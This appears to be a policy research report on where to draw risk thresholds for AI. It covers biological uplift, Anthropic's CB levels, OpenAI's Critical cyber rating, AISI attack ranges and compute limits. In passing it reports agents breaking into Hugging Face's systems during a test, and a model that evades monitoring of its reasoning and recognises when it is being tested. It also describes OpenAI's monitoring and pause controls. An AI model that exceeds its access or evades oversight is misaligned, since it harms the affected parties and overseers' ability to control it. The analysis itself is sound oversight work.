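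There is a gap between writing and doing, but the trial does not show a single threshold that novices either cross or don't. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group had got that far. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. A bright line drawn at completing the whole sequence would not have reflected any of this progress.

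Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. More recent results come mostly from written and computer-based exercises, where AI has always looked strongest.

### From novices to trained users

Dangerous work in biology requires years of training, which keeps most people from attempting it. If AI could replace that training, far more people would be able to try, so the boundary between novices and trained people is an obvious place to consider drawing a line.

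Some novices have already crossed this line on written problems, since Zhang's participants outperformed experts with the help of AI models. But the models often did even better alone, so the novices weren't making full use of them. This suggests that skill in using AI matters as well as knowledge of biology.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports something similar in chemistry. Users with more expertise got more help from the model, but people without specialist knowledge still did significantly better than a group with only the internet. There appears to be no level of user training at which the help suddenly begins.

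One exercise in the same document gives contrary evidence. Six teams worked on a defensive problem in plant disease, each made up of a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using AI. Three of the biologists were specialists in the subject and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours for work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. With only six teams, however, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, so the result is consistent with no difference but does not rule out a real advantage for specialists.

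All six biologists in the exercise had PhDs, so it suggests that AI can narrow the gap between good biologists and the best ones, but it provides no evidence about people with no training. The exercise also didn't require laboratory work. Hong's trial did, but it included only novices.

AI may make experts more dangerous before it can make novices dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A rule based only on whether AI could turn a novice into a threat would not cover these scientists.

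### From single steps to the whole path

AI help with nine of the ten steps in making a weapon is no use to someone who cannot do the tenth, so the point at which AI can help with every step might be a natural place to draw a line. The AI Security Institute's marking scheme for plans uses a similar threshold. A plan that scores below 5 out of 10 lacks at least one essential component and counts as infeasible. Models began to write feasible plans in late 2024.

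Hong's trial covered only part of the path. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, set the tasks separately and simplified some of them. Anthropic came closer to testing the whole path in June 2026, though it tested only planning. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, used Mythos 5 to plan complete scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

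Gains on separate steps also do not simply multiply. If AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three tasks, and the gains multiplied, they would be nearly three times as likely to complete the whole sequence. The estimate from Hong's model for the three core tasks together was only 1.3 times (interval 0.69 to 2.35). One reason is that 55% of people could grow cells without AI, so AI could have raised success on that task by a factor of at most 1.8.

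Whether a model completes the path to a weapon also depends on the user. A trained microbiologist with a laboratory may lack only one skill. A model that supplies it completes the path for that person, but almost everyone else would still be unable to finish. "Help with the whole path" is therefore a single line only for users who start with no relevant skills or equipment.

A fixed test score makes a poor bright line. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks as indicators and considers a score above 0.80 notable. On one of them, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, although two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic does not think the newer model was less able, since its answers were shorter and left out small steps that earn credit under the marking scheme. A strict line at 0.80 on that task would have treated the company's most capable model as safer than two weaker ones.

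### From known weapons to novel ones

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

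There is a good case for a break between copying a known weapon and developing a new one. Someone copying a weapon can rely on existing knowledge, which AI makes easier to find and apply, while developing a new one requires discoveries that few people can make. The June tests partly support this distinction. Mythos 5 reliably combined and extended published work but rarely came up with approaches that reviewers considered really new.

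Yet novelty comes in degrees, from a slight variation on something published to a design without precedent. In November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which thezvi quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, noted that the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations. People can also disagree about how novel something is. Enforcing a line at novelty would require specialists to judge each case, which a bright line is supposed to make unnecessary.

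Anthropic has also changed how it describes the line. In April 2026, CB-2 covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, according to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary. In the later version, the test is whether the model can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists it under the heading of an updated threshold.

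The new wording is closer to a yes-or-no question because it depends on whether a team still needs the specialist, rather than on how much help counts as "significant." But it leaves out models that help specialists a great deal without replacing them, an omission that soon mattered.

### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI first applied stronger biological safeguards without establishing that a model had crossed a line. In May 2025, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 concluded that the company could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift. Anthropic released the model under ASL-3, the stricter of its safeguard levels at the time. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological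 harm.

Opus 4 was among the models available to Hong's participants from the start of the study, which began a month after Anthropic applied the safeguards. The best laboratory evidence about that generation of models shows little or no uplift for novices, but this does not prove the precaution wrong. The study's interval includes the possibility that AI makes success on a typical task 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since people may get better at using AI and developers may build better tools around it.

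CB-1 is also applied as a precaution. In June 2026, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold. It treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which was its default without compelling evidence to the contrary. It did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July, and later for Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to its *Transparency Hub*. Saying that AI has reached CB-1 therefore means that Anthropic can no longer show that its models fall short of the threshold, not that it measured a change in ability on a particular date.

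Declaring a line crossed has not always meant that the specified safeguards were fully in place, either. In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters had been missing from one channel for 11 months. The company had declared the line crossed and specified a safeguard, but outsiders could not have known from the declaration that one channel lacked it.

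Filters also vary in how much they block. Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has extra filters that pass risky requests to a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor. Anthropic says that the protection is as robust as before. Even so, a rule that only required a filter above CB-1 would not specify how much the filter should block.

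### Significant help without crossing CB-2

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it. In the same document, it judged that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It expected the model to speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

The evidence that the model had crossed the threshold included the plant disease exercise, a prediction task on unpublished data in which Mythos 5 did better than any earlier Claude model, and testers' reports that the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist. But the model was weak at open-ended invention and had poor strategic judgement, sometimes identifying a flaw in a plan and carrying out the plan anyway. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results because AI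 tends to do worse in real use, and Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

The two judgements are consistent, because CB-2 depends on whether a model replaces a specialist, while danger also depends on how much the model helps a team that already has one. Suppose, for example, that a team with its own specialist has a 10% chance of success and a model raises this to 20%. The danger from that team has doubled, but the model has not crossed the line because it has not replaced the specialist. Now suppose another model could replace the specialist but would leave the team's chance at 10%. That model would cross the line, but it would change little for a team that could have hired a specialist anyway.

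One defense of Anthropic's definition is that specialists are the bottleneck. If only a few people can do the work and most of them would refuse, a model that replaces them lets teams attempt it that otherwise could not start. On this view, replacing a specialist differs in kind from speeding up a team that already has one. But Anthropic thought models might already be able to replace specialists in a few areas, so even this change could happen one area at a time.

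Anthropic based its safeguards on its own judgement of the danger, without waiting for a model to cross the line. It gave Fable 5 new filters on advanced biology and began to offer Mythos 5's biological abilities only to vetted users. It still thought that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for instance by stealing its weights, and it rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model.

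The verdict has not changed, but it has become less certain over time. On 1 September, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed, based on the public evidence, but found that the conclusion depended heavily on the subjective grades of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. It called for an independent check that also uses unpublished data. Help Net Security lists the AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design among the outside groups that tested Mythos 5.2 before release.

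Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger CB-2 either. Graders in that round estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to match their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden change in advance.

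A numerical threshold would be hard to choose, because the time a model saves depends heavily on the problem the organisers set. In June, graders estimated that an older model saved an average of more than 70 working days on a different problem. A threshold of 30 days would have put that model well above the line and its more capable successor well below it.

### Whether opening the path to novices is a real break

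On one view, none of these boundaries matters much in itself, because risk is the product of several quantities that all change gradually: how able people are with AI's help, how many have access to it, and how hard the physical obstacles are to overcome. Risk doubles if ability doubles and everything else stays the same. If governments then make materials twice as hard to obtain, it may fall back. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, and says that estimates of the risk itself may yield a very broad range instead of a clear line.

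The opposing view is that opening the path to novices would be a real break, because there are so many of them. The following numbers are invented to show the reasoning, not to estimate any real risk. Suppose one person in 100,000 in each group would make an attempt in a given year.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success without AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
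| Successes per year without AI | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of success with AI | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Successes per year with AI | 0.02 | 0.1 |

AI raises the rate of success from about one a century, almost always by an expert, to about one every eight years, usually by a novice. Each novice's chance is still tiny, and an expert's is 2,000 times as high, but novices now account for five sixths of the danger. Someone who looked only at how well each person did would miss this shift towards novices.

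The same numbers also fit the view that risk rises smoothly. If a novice's chance of success rises gradually from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, the expected number of successes by novices rises in proportion, growing a thousandfold. Many more people become relevant to the risk, but there is no jump, even when the novices' expected successes overtake the experts' at 1 in 50,000. A jump would require the chance itself to rise suddenly, for instance because AI removed the one obstacle that had stopped nearly everyone.

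Hong's control group is some evidence against a leap of that kind in the laboratory. Five novices with only the internet completed the core tasks, so people with a stocked laboratory already had a small chance of doing that part of the work. The 1.4-fold uplift measured in the trial would also change little in the example, raising a chance of 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. Obtaining materials and a place to work may be much harder for a novice than the tasks in the trial, and advice from a model does not supply either.

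The result also depends heavily on persistence, because the example assumes that novices who make an attempt are as committed as experts. If only one in a hundred novices kept going long enough to matter, their successes would fall to 0.001 a year, far fewer than the experts'. Helping trained people would then be more dangerous than helping novices, and a line drawn at help for novices would be in the wrong place.

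Companies can limit how many people use a model even when they cannot agree on how capable it is. The division between Fable and Mythos, for example, reserves the strongest biological help for people Anthropic has vetted. Such limits may not last, because developers cannot control who uses a downloadable model, and the AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that downloadable models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

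Testers would struggle to find the break even if there were one. In the invented example, the danger comes mostly from novices who succeed once in 10,000 attempts. A laboratory trial would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate. The largest such trial so far, by Hong and colleagues, had 153.

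## Autonomous cyberattack and OpenAI's Critical level

Skill at cyberattack is easier to test than help with biological weapons. Testers can let a model attack a simulated network by itself and see whether it gets in, without a laboratory or thousands of volunteers. It should therefore be easier to establish that a model has crossed a line in cyberattack than in biology. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that its Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI had given that rating.

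### What High and Critical mean

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the wording of OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels, which date from April 2025. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It might do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-defended) targets or the process of finding and exploiting flaws that matter to attackers.

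A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working attacks. Zero-days are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The levels differ mostly in degree. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* said High covers models that can develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, which is close to the first route to Critical. That route differs largely in requiring attacks on "many" such systems, across a range of severities and without a human involved. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". It also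 pointed out that AI might help human attackers enormously before it automated their work.

### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI's models had been improving quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the score on one exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI began to plan as though each new model might reach the High level, and in February 2026 it first treated one as High, as a precaution. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that after several days of tests OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level.

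By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to drop the qualification. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

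These results fit the first route to Critical fairly well, but they cover only two systems, a browser and an operating system, and the definition requires many. OpenAI therefore still had to use its judgement to get from the results to the rating. The published evidence also came from OpenAI's own evaluation. A company has less reason to exaggerate a finding that delays its product than one that clears it for release, though this finding also advertised the model's skill.

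### What the designation triggered

Critical is a bright line in OpenAI's framework but not a red line, because the company may still develop and release a model at that level if its safeguards reduce the risks enough.

In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also monitored everything Astra did with tools from 7 August, whereas for slightly weaker models it required this only in training and tests. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff can't dismiss one of the most serious alerts within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

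OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. However, it attributes the two-week pause to a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The incident and the approach to the Critical level led to overlapping measures within weeks of each other, so it is hard to know how much the threshold would have achieved alone.

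The roll-out began on 3 September, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and two days after the Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company at first limited the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed to refuse about one in twelve, although OpenAI has further layers of protection. Whether these safeguards reduce the risk "sufficiently" is another judgement, and the framework gives no number for it.

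### Above the highest line

Three more models received the Critical rating by mid-November. Mehraj reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to a few vetted customers on 5 November. OpenAI said the model had helped it find 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser and build working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Defenders can use such findings to fix software before criminals exploit it, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun releasing fixes.

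On 17 November, OpenAI gave the same rating to two general models in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). There is no higher level, so both would get this rating even if one were much more dangerous. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards OpenAI relies on at this level, so the risk could grow without any model crossing a further line.

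OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. A Critical rating evidently wasn't enough to prevent a public release, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had that rating.

### Whether finishing an attack is a natural break

A complete attack looks like a natural place for a line, because an intruder either takes over a network or does not. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this on simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of the same model. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve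 Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder network, Zero Energy.

| Reported | Model | Network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
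| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The first complete attack on The Last Ones was a smaller advance than it sounds. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed 22. Because the steps are chained, a moderate gain in the average can produce the first few complete attacks. The samples are also small. Opus 4.6 failed in all ten of its attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten.

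Whether a model finishes also depends on its token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and expected it to do better with more. A rule based on finishing would have to specify a token budget, and an attacker with more money could exceed it.

Zero Energy is better evidence of a break. Its designers gave it stronger defences and did not plant a way in. The models received one goal and no instructions on how to reach it, and they did original security research of a kind AISI had not seen before. This is close to the second route to Critical, and the evidence comes from an outside body, though three months after OpenAI's announcement. The split in results also falls exactly where OpenAI drew its line, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company rates High, failed every time.

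A pass-or-fail test will show such a split whenever its difficulty lies between two models' abilities, even if those abilities are close. Other measures show smaller gaps between the models. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the High-rated GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% on a test called ExploitGym, while the Critical-rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber scored 42.4% and 48.5%. These three scores don't indicate where a line should go. Progress also continued after the first success on Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per success of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, with the median time falling from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

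The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a network setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

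But the same agency noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Criminals can choose weak targets, and AISI had concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had access. Models well below Critical could therefore cause serious harm, because that level concerns only hardened targets. By December, AI-assisted attacks had struck the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The attackers may have used much weaker models than Astra.

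### A smooth trend and the models above it

AISI also tracks time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. Leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, also found that growth had sped up, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

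Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above AISI's trend. In May, the institute could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, partly because its test tasks were too short to show how far above the trend Mythos Preview was. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI had deliberately kept the token limit low.

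AISI wrote in December that the pace since April had been "striking" and that it had no evidence of a coming slowdown. That makes a faster trend more likely than a single jump, though success on one network can't be plotted on the time-horizon curve. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. If specialists with early access to models can be this wrong about when a line will be crossed, a government is unlikely to get much warning from a line drawn at this sort of success.

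### Three companies, three answers

Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of the three leading companies as they stood in July 2026.

| Company | Threshold | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | – |
| Google DeepMind | One | How much extra harm the model's help would cause |
| OpenAI | Two (High and Critical) | What the model can do |

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed sophisticated cyberattack as a possible serious risk but set no threshold, because the company wasn't yet sure where it should lie. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the category without having set one, though it still tests for the ability.

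Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which Anterola and colleagues calculate for each type of attack by multiplying the attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million in harm, for an expected harm of $20 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, an increase of $25 million. If restricting the model to vetted customers cuts that increase to a fifth, it falls to $5 million. Only the public version would then exceed a limit of $10 million in added harm, whereas OpenAI's levels would treat both versions alike.

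The real figures are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other inputs as illustrative.

The companies' disagreement is some evidence that there is no obvious break on the way to autonomous attack. They have similar models and comparable expertise, so if one point clearly stood out, they would probably have put their lines near it. This isn't conclusive, since companies also choose thresholds to suit their businesses, and they wrote these before any model had completed an attack on Zero Energy. The disagreement is also only partial, since Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. The two companies could plausibly adopt a common line there.

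Neither of the other companies has an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level, and Anterola and colleagues think a common line at that level is unachievable for now. A competitor with a model as capable as Astra would have had no matching threshold to report crossing. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for harmonised transparency and accountability rules across the leading developers, which would let outsiders compare such models even if the companies kept different lines.

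## Training compute

Companies that set capability thresholds have to judge what each model can do, and they have set those thresholds at different levels. Lawmakers who want to single out the most advanced models have mostly used quantities they can count instead. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), governments' AI-specific thresholds were based mainly on training compute as of January 2025.

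General capability rises fairly smoothly with training compute, and the abilities that do appear suddenly appear at different scales. Nobody claims that a model changes in kind when its training passes 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Compute thresholds are appealing for practical reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points out that compute broadly tracks capability and that outsiders can check it without seeing a company's trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms.

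Compute differs from capability most in how early developers can predict it. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will exceed a compute limit. Testers can only find out what a model can do once it exists, and forecasts of capability can be badly wrong, as the AI Security Institute found with its Zero Energy network.

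### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text and adjusting its parameters when it is wrong. Each prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the European Union's limit. A more detailed calculation, which allows for the extra work of processing long texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

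An inspector can check the total against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the run and the share of the top speed the chips achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training runs usually achieve 20% to 60% of the top speed. At 40%, Meta's chips would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is a normal length for a large run. If a company reported that total for a two-week run on the same chips, the inspector would know that the report was wrong.

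When researchers have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. A run of 7 × 10²⁴ operations might then be estimated at 1.4 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put it above the EU's line. The effect is limited because the compute used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a factor of two is about half a year's growth.

It is harder to decide which operations count toward training compute than to add them up. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ operations each and merges them into one. The total could be 10²⁶, or it could be 10²⁵ if only the largest component counts. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest, for simplicity, though they acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. They would also exclude the operations used to generate synthetic training data that several models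 can share, but a recital of the EU's AI Act lists such data generation among the activities that count. The European Commission (2025) has issued guidelines with an annex on what to count. Any definition gives developers a reason to prefer designs that keep the official count low.

Outsiders also can't yet check the figures as easily as the theory suggests. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments with compute thresholds rely on companies' own reports and have no independent technical means of confirming that a figure is accurate or that a company has declared all its runs. Cloud providers hold records that would help, and a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would be a reason to investigate. But Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act lets officials demand the cloud providers' data.

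### Lines in law and proposal

| Measure | Limit | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and security | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and a cost above $100 million | Safety duties | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public reports on safety, with more duties for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
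| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties for large companies | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Compute Pause Button | 10²⁵, as an example | No further training | Proposal |

In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has met or will meet the threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

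A provider can overturn the presumption. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that the provider bears the burden of proof and that the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. The threshold is therefore a clear trigger, but the Commission can still judge models on either side of it case by case.

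These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An amendment in July postponed many of the Act's other rules but left the duties for the largest models on schedule (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

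President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The order was rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to Raman and colleagues, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still use the 10²⁶ figure.

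Other proposals would use a compute limit as a red line. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set size, partly through limits built into the chips. It gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. Llama 3.1 had passed that figure more than a year earlier, so that ceiling would have forbidden new runs on the scale of a model that anyone could already download.

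*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a similar plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. Governments would prohibit training above a compute threshold but allow existing models to keep running. They would also move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and let rival states verify their compliance.

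### How the numbers were chosen

The limits reflect which models their drafters wanted to cover. Erben and colleagues think 10²⁵ operations was probably meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time. The American limit of 10²⁶ excluded every model that existed when it was set. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 about 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ and no known model exceeded 10²⁶.

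A limit chosen this way has to move to keep covering the same share of the field. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ as an emerging standard that is intended to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems. Erben and colleagues would likewise use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended raising the EU's limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, because the current limit would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk and might leave the regulator with too many models to examine. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

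The EU hasn't made the change. France and Germany pushed for a higher limit to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to an update. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the limit in force.

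### How a fixed number drifts

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of capability with less compute. If a given level takes 10²⁵ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, the same level will take 10²⁵/gᵗ operations after t years. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60.

| | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
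| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take 289 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 11 days. If it improved sixfold a year, they could do it in 32 hours. At the highest rate, sixtyfold a year, a single chip could do it in 32 hours. That is hard to believe, which suggests that such a fast rate cannot last long or applies only to some abilities.

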